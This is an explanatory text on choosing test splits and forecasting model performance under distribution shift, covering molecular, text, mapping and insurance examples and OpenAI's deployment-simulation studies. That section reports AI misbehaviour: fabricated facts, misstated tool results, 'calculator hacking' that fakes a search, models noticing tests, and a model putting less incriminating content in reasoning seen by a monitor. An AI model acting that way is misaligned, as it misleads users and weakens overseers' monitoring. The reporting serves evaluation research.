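Two larger comparisons found that scaffold splits are hardly more difficult than random ones. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (Fooladi, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on eight datasets. *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* (Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester, 2025) tested four types of model on 60 datasets, each recording how molecules affect one line of cancer cells. Guo and colleagues explain that two scaffolds may differ by a single atom, or one may be part of the other. A scaffold split treats molecules with such similar scaffolds as unrelated, so it can put one in the training data and the other in the test set.

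Both teams found that a cluster split was the hardest for the models. It works as follows:

1. Describe each molecule by a fingerprint, a long list of yes-or-no entries for the small arrangements of atoms it contains.
2. Compress the fingerprint into a few coordinates with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar molecules close together.
3. Merge neighbouring molecules into clusters.
4. Hold out whole clusters.

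The choice of split also affects whether a team can pick its model with an ordinary test set. Fooladi and colleagues compared models' scores on molecules like those in the training data with their scores on held-out groups. The correlation was about 0.9 for groups defined by scaffold and about 0.4 for groups defined by cluster. So the best model on familiar molecules will probably do well on new scaffolds, but may not on a new region of chemistry.

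A harder split isn't necessarily more realistic. Guo and colleagues recommend cluster splits because they want to imitate searches through enormous libraries of compounds, most of which look nothing like typical training molecules. But *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites Sheridan's earlier finding that splits with very dissimilar training and test sets gave estimates that were too pessimistic, while time-based splits came closest to performance on molecules that chemists tested later. The survey also cites Walters's objection that the clusters often differ greatly in size, which can make scores more variable.

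These recommendations fit different uses. A chemist who spends next year modifying this year's compounds will mostly need predictions for close relatives, so a cluster split would make the model seem less accurate than it will be. Someone searching a library of billions of compounds will need predictions for many unfamiliar ones. A time-based split suits the chemist better, but most public datasets of molecules don't record when each one was made or tested.

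### Making the test data as different as possible

An adversarial split is an attempt to construct the worst case from existing data. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) tested whether such splits predict performance on new text better than random ones do. They measured the difference between two sets of sentences by Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Finding the split with the largest distance would take too long, so they picked a sentence at random, used its nearest neighbours as the test set and trained on everything else. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. They also tried a simpler rule, testing on the longest 10% of sentences.

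They then compared each split with new samples from similar sources, such as articles from another news agency or tweets from a later day. Most scores in the table are error reductions, meaning the share of a simple baseline's error that the model removes. If the baseline is right 50% of the time and the model 90%, the model removes 80% of the error and scores 0.8. For translation quality, the table gives the error itself, so lower is better.

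| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
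| Rating translations (error) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

Random splits underestimated the error on new data for all seven tasks. The gap was largest for detecting swapped words, where the model's error was about 80% lower than the baseline's on random splits but only 45% lower on new data. If the baseline guesses right half the time, accuracy fell from about 90% to 72.5%.

Scores on adversarial splits were the closest on average to scores on the new samples, with a mean squared error of 0.011 (the rounded scores in the table give 0.013), compared with 0.015 for the longest sentences and 0.030 for random splits. But adversarial splits overestimated performance on four of the seven tasks, so an adversarial score isn't a safe lower limit on future performance.

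Most of this advantage comes from two tasks, identifying a word and detecting swapped words, which together account for nearly 90% of the squared error of random splits. On the other five tasks, the mean squared error, calculated from the table, is 0.0054 for random splits and 0.0043 for adversarial ones, and testing on the longest sentences has a larger error than either. The experiments give good evidence that random splits were too optimistic for these models, which are now old, but only weak evidence that an adversarial split will be closer than a random one on any particular task.

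Rearranging old text can't reproduce everything that changes in new text. In a separate experiment, Søgaard and colleagues trained headline-generation models on news from 1994–1998 or from 1999–2003 and tested both on news from 2004. The advantage over copying the article's first sentence was about half as large with the older training data as with the newer. One cause was that the spelling "US" had been replacing "U.S.", a trend that hardly appears in the older articles. Reweighting old data, which a later section covers, has the same limit.

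Random splits also favoured the wrong version of the part-of-speech tagger. Removing a component that accounts for neighbouring tags lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on new text. Søgaard and colleagues recommend collecting several independent test sets, and using several biased splits only when that isn't feasible.

*Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) presents a more systematic way to find a difficult test set of molecules. The method scores each group of molecules by its distance from the centre of the dataset and its average distance from the ten nearest groups. The most remote groups, which contain about 20% of the molecules, become the test set. The method doesn't use labels, so it can't select molecules because a model gets them wrong. It tests performance at the edge of the dataset, and whether that is the right test depends on how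 many future molecules will lie there.

### The dispute over maps

Scientists make maps of forests and crops by training a model on satellite images of places where they know what is on the ground, then running it on images of everywhere else. Nearby places tend to look alike and have similar vegetation. If a researcher measured twenty plots in one valley, a random split will probably put some of them in the training data and others in the test set.

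Supporters of spatial cross-validation argue that random splits hide this dependence and make the map look too accurate. Roth makes the same point about any data with spatial structure. Spatial cross-validation instead divides the area into blocks, tests on each block in turn and trains on the rest, often leaving out a strip of plots around the test block. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products*, warn against using Sentinel-2 satellite image tiles as blocks, because the tiles overlap and the same ground can appear on both sides of the split.

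Critics reply that blocks can make a map look less accurate than it is. A block removes every training plot near the test plots, but the finished map will include many places that have one nearby. If the map's error rate depends on the distance to the nearest training plot, the blocked test will misstate the error rate in those places.

| | Within 1 km | 1 to 20 km | Over 20 km | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
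| Error rate at that distance | 5% | 15% | 30% | |
| Share of test plots, random split | 90% | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Share of test plots, large blocks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Share of the mapped area | 10% | 60% | 30% | 18.5% |

The random split gives an error rate about a third of the true rate because the plots are clustered. The block split gives an error rate more than 1.5 times the true rate.

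The critics instead propose drawing a probability sample of places from the whole mapped area, finding out what is there and comparing it with the map. On average, such a sample has the same distances to the training plots as the map, so it gives 18.5% however much neighbouring places resemble one another. No split is needed, so the model can train on all the old plots. Sialelli and colleagues report that the cropland layer of WorldCereal, a global crop map, was checked against a probability sample, while ECHOSAT, a map of tree heights, was checked against its makers' own test set.

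The critics are right about how to measure the accuracy of a finished map, but their method usually requires new fieldwork. When that is impossible, the best way to split the existing plots depends on where they are. If they are a random sample of the area, a random split is reasonable, because the held-out plots are about as far from the training plots as the rest of the map is. If they cluster along roads or around research stations, the evaluator can choose test plots whose distances to the remaining training plots match those of the mapped area. Holding out large blocks is the right test for other purposes, such as extending the map to a country with no plots.

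### Matching the split to the expected gap

The same reasoning applies outside map-making. The test data should differ from the training data in the same way and to about the same degree as future inputs will differ from all the data the final model trains on.

The right split depends on how the model will be used as well as on the data. In an example from *Beyond IID*, two analysts have the same card payment records. One wants to find fraud among past payments that nobody has investigated. Those payments come from the same period as the labelled ones, so a random split is right, and a time-based split would make the model look worse than it is. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and needs a time-based split, because the model will only check payments made after its training data.

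Future data often differs from existing data in more than one way. A company that will sell a diagnostic model to new hospitals next year should train on the earlier records of some hospitals and test on the later records of others. If it split only by time, both sets would contain the same hospitals, and if only by hospital, the same years.

If the evaluator has some unlabelled examples of future inputs, they can measure how far those inputs are from the training data. They find the distance from each example to the most similar training example, then choose a split that gives similar distances between the test and training sets. Guo and colleagues mention a benchmark for molecules that works this way. The method is only as good as its measure of distance, which should track how hard an input is for the model. If the distance to future data is unknown, the evaluator can report scores from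 a random split and from one or two harder ones, without treating the lowest score as a guaranteed minimum on future data.

For model C, the insurance company should hold out the last few months of handwritten pages, which come from both returning and new customers. If about 30% of those pages are by writers in the earlier data, the score will average the correct 66%. If the company expects its branches to bring in more new customers than before, it can weight the scores for returning and new customers by the shares it expects.

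## Sampling current use to predict how a new model will behave

A company that already runs a model can test a new one on its users' recent inputs, which represent future inputs better than a held-out part of an old dataset does. It runs the new model on them before release and counts the failures. For example, the insurance company could have model B read the documents that model A handled last month. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations and calls it deployment simulation. OpenAI also compared its estimates with what happened in later use, which most of the sampling studies described so far did not do.

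### The procedure

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the drawn message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
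4. Write fixed grading instructions for each listed kind, grade the replies, and freeze the share of bad ones as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

Because every eligible message has the same chance of selection, the share of bad replies estimates the future rate without weighting. The new model writes only one reply, in a conversation whose earlier replies came from the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

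Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all transcripts from ordinary evaluations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes and reconstructed the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts afterwards.

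They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The other used "challenging prompts", which are real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used these in its published safety reports.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. The comparison with challenging prompts covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases.

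| Cases | Direction right, simulation | Direction right, challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| The same, leaving out extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Real rate changed by less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Three of the baseline's six misses in the top row were for extremism. No model failed on any of the difficult extremism prompts, so the baseline predicted no change each time. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance. Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right in 84% of cases where the change was at least 1.5-fold.

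Before release, nobody knows which rates will change that much, so a developer can't tell which forecasts the 92% applies to. But the developer does know how large a change the simulation predicts for each rate. According to the published rates, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it appears, because the rates range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies and common misbehaviours mostly stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes the rates would not change.

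The next table shows three of the best GPT-5.4 forecasts and three of the worst, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Emotional reliance (encouraging harmful dependency) | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
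| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate of this behavior was 21 times too low. It implied that the rate would fall to about a sixth of its previous level, but the rate tripled.

The simulation did not beat the assumption of unchanged rates in the researchers' preregistered test (p = 0.66). The test scores each forecast by how improbable the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were right, then averages over the categories. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Common misbehaviours have the most influence on this score. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, but a much worse one without tool results, where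 it did well. Twenty categories are too few to settle which method is better.

Calculated from the same rates, the typical error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 1.5, both for the simulation and for the assumption that rates would not change. The largest error was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the assumption of no change. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but looking only at those categories puts the assumption of no change at a disadvantage.

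The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline. The revised forecasts beat the challenging-prompts baseline with p = 0.006, but this weakened to p = 0.047 when the team corrected an error that had put that baseline at a disadvantage. Because the team made the correction after seeing the outcomes, it doesn't treat the result as confirmatory.

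### Separating changed conversations from an unrealistic simulation

A forecast can miss because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real service. To separate the two, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then simulated it again, this time on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. The error then splits into two factors:

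forecast ÷ real rate = (simulated rate, old conversations ÷ simulated rate, new conversations) × (simulated rate, new conversations ÷ real rate)

Only the conversations differ in the first factor, and only the environment differs in the second. The two factors can cancel, which makes the forecast right by luck. This happens if, for example, the old conversations double the rate and the simulated environment halves it.

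The environment caused most of the error in the least accurate forecasts. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real service, a problem they say they have since fixed.

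A developer can measure the environment error before release by simulating the current model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rate with the known real rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives a median error of a factor of 1.2 for this check, mostly within the range expected by chance.

For the GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI also compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate instead of the old model's real rate. If the simulation misses half of all cases for both models, a real rise from 20 to 30 per 100,000 appears as a rise from 10 to 15, which is still 50%. The method fails when the simulated environment affects the two models differently, for instance because the new one uses tools more often.

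OpenAI had also estimated rates for GPT-5.5 before releasing it, but never checked those estimates fairly against real use. By the time the outcomes were available, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that the figures were no longer comparable. A team that wants a record of its accuracy should keep running the old procedure until it has checked the forecast made with it.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access.

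They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% with it, where random guessing would give 50%. The team had tuned the simulation against this same judge, so another judge might do better. More direct evidence is that GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in the simulation were close to its real rates in the same kind of work.

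### Excluded conversations and imperfect grading

A uniform sample represents only the conversations it was drawn from. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, conversations by OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API requests from outside software, sessions with the coding agent Codex, and anything with a file attached. The staff coding sessions were a separate experiment.

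These exclusions could matter as much as the forecast errors. Suppose the excluded conversations made up a quarter of the total and had three times the misbehaviour rate of the rest. The overall rate would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 times the forecast, even if the forecast were perfect for the included conversations. Checking the forecast after release can't reveal this error, because the later measurement leaves out the same conversations.

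The check after release can also miss grading errors, because the same model grades the simulated and the real replies. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000, which is more than the total OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 in five of the 20 categories. The forecast could then look accurate even if both the predicted and the measured rates consisted mostly of false alarms.

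Grading errors can also differ between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader looked for misbehaviour in the models' written reasoning, but the card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning, although Astra also did better than Sol in tests of the models' actions. OpenAI warns that the simulation is better evidence about use by its own staff than about use by the public.

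### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users shared their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. The team drew 100,000 of these conversations and had every new model rewrite the last reply in each.

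The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use such forecasts to find out which failures are common and which are rare, but they are weak evidence that one model is safer than another.

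Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked at the errors more closely, using five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the forecasts fell between about one eleventh of the real rate and eleven times it. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Conversations like these contain little of the long, tool-based work that people now give to models. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to such work as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all the dishonesty categories, so a few extreme misses probably account for most of it.

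WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, even though the models in the original conversations had never done it. Old inputs can therefore reveal new misbehaviour if the requests that provoke it were already common.

Outsiders also can't see the models' private reasoning, which the grader used to judge dishonesty. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, the average error in the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without that reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance.

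An outside evaluator could improve on a WildChat sample by giving more weight to long conversations, if someone published how common they are today. Reweighting would not add agent sessions, which the collection lacks.

### How far back to sample

Recent inputs are usually the most similar to future inputs, but sampling from a longer period covers more seasons and unusual events. Williams and colleagues chose the longer period. For GPT-5.4, they used conversations from 11 December to 31 January to predict behaviour between 12 and 26 March, so even the newest conversations were almost six weeks old when that period began.

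They later concluded that more recent data might have been better. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. The change between models was larger only in the quarter of categories with the largest variation. This evidence is weak, because OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions between releases, which could have caused some of the weekly variation.

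Suppose the insurance company's share of handwritten pages grows by one percentage point a month and its share of typed forms shrinks by the same amount. Model A reads 95% of typed forms and 50% of handwritten pages correctly, so its accuracy falls by 0.45 points a month. A test set drawn evenly from the past year is six months old on average and overstates current accuracy by 2.7 points. One drawn from the past month overstates it by only about 0.2 points. Using the shorter period does not reduce precision, because the company receives at least 10,000 documents a week and can label only 1,000.

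A single month can still be misleading if it follows a hailstorm. The company can compare periods of different lengths on old records, using several cut-off dates as in the time-based splits described earlier.

### Renewing a test set

A labelled test set ages in the same way. With 1,000 randomly sampled, labelled inputs and 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 points. At 0.45 points a month, ageing adds that much bias in just under three months, so the company should renew its test set about once a quarter. A company whose inputs change more slowly can wait longer.

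Renewing the test set gradually takes less work, but the set always lags behind current use. If the company replaces the oldest 100 of its 1,000 documents each month, the documents will be 4.5 months old on average just after each replacement, and the set will overstate accuracy by about 2 points for as long as the trend lasts.

Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues (2020), in *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set*, compared ways of updating a test set whose mix of examples no longer matched the inputs in use. They added newly labelled examples in 40 small batches. If they kept all the old examples, these still made up half of the final set, but if they removed an equal number of old examples with each batch, the final set matched the current mix.

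They also used unlabelled current inputs. They measured how often the model was right at each confidence level on the labelled examples, then applied those rates to the unlabelled inputs. Together with reweighting, this reduced the number of new labels needed for a given error by 80% to 100%, with 100% meaning the old labels were enough.

These savings depend on how the experiments produced the change. Taskazan and colleagues split each dataset into two groups, such as bank customers contacted by mobile phone and all other customers, and changed only the groups' shares, not the inputs within each group. Reweighting can't correct for changes within a group, such as blurrier photos, so those still require new labels.

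In one version, the team labelled the examples whose outcomes were hardest to predict and deleted the easiest ones, so the plain average over the test set no longer estimated accuracy in use.

Whenever evaluators renew a test set, they should also run the old model on the new set. Otherwise they can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or from the data. OpenAI reruns earlier models for each system card and warns readers not to compare scores between cards, because its datasets and graders change.

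### Users who adapt and failures too rare to sample

A better model may attract harder requests than the old model received, so past inputs may not represent its future use. Suppose the insurance company replaces model A with model B, which is better at reading handwriting. Model B scores 82.6% on next year's expected mix of documents. If customers notice the improvement and handwriting rises from 20% to 30% of documents, with typed forms and photos at 35% each, its accuracy will be 80.4%. That is barely above the 80% expected of model A, but model A would score only about 76% on the new mix.

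In the GPT-5.4 study, changes in conversations threw predictions off by a factor of at most about 2.5. But the GPT-5 models were similar products released a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues caution against expecting errors this small when a model gains substantially new abilities. Releasing the model to a small random group of users first would give the developer conversations that already reflect some of the ways users adapt to it.

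The simulation can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

Estimates are also imprecise for misbehaviour that does appear in the sample. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 replies contains five cases on average, with a standard error of about 2.2, so chance alone can easily make a forecast off by a factor of 1.5.

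An unlisted misbehaviour has to be even more common before an audit will find it. The researchers searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds and found none. They conclude only that no new kind occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. This limit is higher than the 0.4 given by the rule of three because they assumed that the search would reliably detect a misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. The main evidence that the search works is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

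Williams and colleagues suggest sampling conversations that are likely to produce rare failures more often, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. This can't help test a tool that the old model lacked, because no past conversation contains a request to use it. Developers have to write those tests themselves, and the tests can show that a failure is possible but not how often users will encounter it.

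## Reporting accuracy when the future mix of inputs is unknown

The insurance company's forecast of 40% typed forms, 40% photos and 20% handwriting rests on a small pilot, a count of branch post and a guess by the claims staff. Any of these could be wrong. The company can decide which mixes are plausible and report the range of accuracies across them, instead of relying on one mix.

A simple way to set the limits is to let each share vary between its archive value, in case nothing changes, and its forecast value. That gives 40–70% typed forms, 25–40% photos and 5–20% handwriting. Model A's accuracy then lies between 80% and 89%, before allowing for sampling error.

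### Finding the bounds

If lₖ and uₖ are the limits on the share pₖ of kind k, and aₖ is the model's accuracy on that kind, the lower bound is the solution to this problem:

minimise Σ pₖaₖ, subject to lₖ ≤ pₖ ≤ uₖ and Σ pₖ = 1

This is a linear programme, because the quantity to minimise and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknown shares. Maximising the same sum gives the upper bound.

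With one range per kind, the company can solve it by hand. It starts by giving every kind its minimum share, which uses 40% + 25% + 5% = 70%. For the lower bound, it assigns the remaining 30% to the least accurate kinds first. It adds 15% to handwriting, which reaches its limit, and the other 15% to photos, so the worst mix is 40% typed forms, 40% photos and 20% handwriting. For the upper bound, it assigns all 30% to typed forms, so the best mix is 70/25/5.

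A standard solver can also use more complicated knowledge. If the company is sure that photos will outnumber handwritten pages by at least three to one, handwriting can't exceed 13.3%, and the lower bound rises from 80% to 83%.

A weighted average always reaches its highest and lowest values at extreme mixes, which are mixes that aren't blends of others in the set. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) uses this to reduce an infinite set of mixes to a short list. The company's ranges have four extreme mixes.

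| Typed / photo / handwritten | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 25 / 5 | 89% | 87.25% | +1.75 points |
| 55 / 40 / 5 | 86.75% | 86.35% | +0.4 |
| 55 / 25 / 20 | 82.25% | 83.5% | −1.25 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 80% | 82.6% | −2.6 |

The company can't say which model will be better, because the difference in the last column changes sign. It should compare the models using that column, not by checking whether their accuracy ranges overlap. Suppose it learns that handwriting will make up at least 15% of documents. Model A's range becomes 80–84.5% and model B's becomes 82.6–84.75%. Most of model B's range lies inside model A's, but model B is more accurate by at least 0.25 percentage points at every mix that is still possible.

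If the accuracies are estimates, the company would test whether model B's lead is statistically significant at each extreme mix. Hait points out that running several tests doesn't require a stricter threshold. If the claim "B is better at every mix" is false, it is false at some extreme mix, and the test at that mix has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing.

The same calculation works without a list of input kinds if the evaluator can give a range for how much weight each example might get. *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations* (2021) uses it to apply an experiment's results from one place to another. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) shows that the worst case sets nearly every weight to its minimum or maximum, so finding it takes little computation.

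### Allocating labels for several mixes

The standard error also depends on the mix. For a mix with shares pₖ, the variance of the estimate is Σ pₖ²aₖ(1 − aₖ)/nₖ, which is also largest at an extreme mix. The table gives model A's standard error, in percentage points, for five ways of dividing 1,000 labels.

| Allocation | Typed / photo / handwritten labels | 70/25/5 mix | 40/40/20 mix | Worst of all conceivable mixes |
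|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive shares | 700 / 250 / 50 | 0.93 | 1.77 | 7.1 |
| Largest plausible shares | 538 / 308 / 154 | 0.89 | 1.27 | 4.0 |
| Equal | 333 / 333 / 333 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 2.7 |
| Neyman, for 40/40/20 | 251 / 461 / 288 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 2.9 |
| Variance of each stratum | 104 / 350 / 546 | 1.59 | 1.28 | 2.1 |

In each row, the larger of the figures for the two named mixes is also the largest standard error for any mix within the company's ranges. By that measure, the archive's shares are the worst choice, at 1.77 points, and Neyman allocation for the 40/40/20 mix is the best possible, at 1.10, because no allocation has a smaller standard error at 40/40/20 and this one's is no larger at any other plausible mix. In a related problem, Hait calls the mix that determines the best allocation "least-favourable". That mix can be a blend of several extreme mixes, but here it is a single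 extreme mix.

Neyman allocation requires a guess at the model's accuracy on each kind of document. Equal allocation needs no guess and is nearly as good here, at 1.14 points. Sampling each kind in proportion to its largest plausible share also needs no guess, and Hait proves that it keeps the largest weight on any example as low as possible. With the company's ranges, no document needs a weight above 1.3, whereas a handwritten page drawn in proportion to the archive needs a weight of 4 under the forecast mix.

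If the company rules out no future mix, it has to consider a year in which every document is handwritten. The worst standard error is then the largest one for any single stratum. *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues, 2015) shows that sampling each stratum in proportion to its variance, aₖ(1 − aₖ), minimises this worst case. This makes all the standard errors equal. If one were larger, moving labels to that stratum would lower the maximum. The worst variance is the sum of the stratum variances divided by n, here 0.4575/1,000, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points.

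This protection makes the accuracy estimate less precise if the mix turns out to be ordinary. With only 104 typed forms in the test set, the standard error at the archive's mix is 1.59 points, compared with about 1 point under equal allocation. A company that can rule out an all-handwriting year should take that into account when allocating its test set.

The variances are unknown at the start, so Carpentier and colleagues propose estimating them during labeling. The evaluator first labels two examples from each stratum, then computes an upper confidence limit on each stratum's variance and divides it by the number of labels the stratum already has. The evaluator takes the next example from the stratum with the highest result. A stratum with only a few labels keeps a high upper limit even if the model got all of those examples right, so early luck doesn't exclude it from further sampling.

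Once the labels are in, the company can combine both kinds of uncertainty by taking the lowest and highest ends of the 95% intervals across the extreme mixes. With the Neyman allocation, this puts model A's accuracy between about 78% and 91%. More labels would narrow this range by at most 2 points at each end. Only better information about the mix can narrow the remaining 9 points.

That interval is valid for whichever plausible mix turns out to be the true one. It may not be valid for a mix that a reader picks to suit them after seeing the results. To cover that case, the company needs intervals that hold for all the strata at once, and Hait finds that combining these produces a wide interval. With three equally important strata, the combined interval is at least 1.7 times as wide as one for a single mix chosen in advance.

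### Importance weighting and its two conditions

If the company has unlabelled examples of future inputs, such as last week's post, it can estimate the change in the mix instead of bounding it. The usual method comes from Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. In covariate shift, a term that *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits to Shimodaira, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Shimodaira weighted the examples used to fit a model, and evaluators can apply the same weights to test examples:

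w(x) = p_future(x) / p_test(x), and R̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)ℓᵢ

An input that will be four times as common in future data as in the test set gets a weight of 4. On average over many test sets, each input then contributes its loss times its future probability, so the weighted loss averages out to the expected loss on future data.

For the three kinds of document, these are the weights of 0.57, 1.6 and 4 from before. The formula also works for features that don't divide into kinds, such as the length of a prompt. Chung, Haas and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization*, describe a common way to estimate the weights. The evaluator trains a classifier to tell test inputs from new ones. If q(x) is its estimate of the chance that x came from the test set, and n_test and n_new are the sizes of the two sets, then

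w(x) ≈ (n_test/n_new) × (1/q(x) − 1)

If 1,000 documents come from the archive and 1,000 from a future that matches the forecast, 50 of the archive documents and 200 of the future ones are handwritten. A good classifier therefore gives a handwritten document a 20% chance of coming from the archive, so its weight is 1/0.2 − 1 = 4.

**The same input must still have the same answer.** Suppose the company begins to receive forms from a country where people write the month before the day. On those forms, "03/04" means 4 March instead of 3 April. The images look the same, so the weights don't change, and the estimate misses the new errors. Weighting only by kind also requires accuracy within each kind to stay the same, so blurrier photos would make the estimate wrong too.

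When the evaluator doubts this condition, they can again use bounds. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026), written for medical trials, first weights the outcomes to match the target population, then lets each weight grow or shrink by up to a factor Λ. A linear programme finds the lowest and highest averages these weights allow. If model A's weighted accuracy is 80% and Λ is 1.2, its mistakes could make up from 20%/1.2 = 16.7% to 20% × 1.2 = 24% of the total, so its accuracy is between 76% and 83.3%. Λ can't be estimated from the data, so the evaluator has to choose a value and defend it.

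**Every future kind must already be in the test set.** *KMM-CP* (2026), which applies these weights to sets of predicted answers, formally requires that any input that can occur in future has some chance of occurring in the existing data. Weighting cannot make up for a missing kind, such as the new spelling that Søgaard and colleagues found in later news articles. Chung and colleagues trained an image classifier on black dogs and on cats of every colour except black, then tested it on cats and dogs of all colours. Weighting the training images helped only slightly, because there were almost no black cats to give more weight to.

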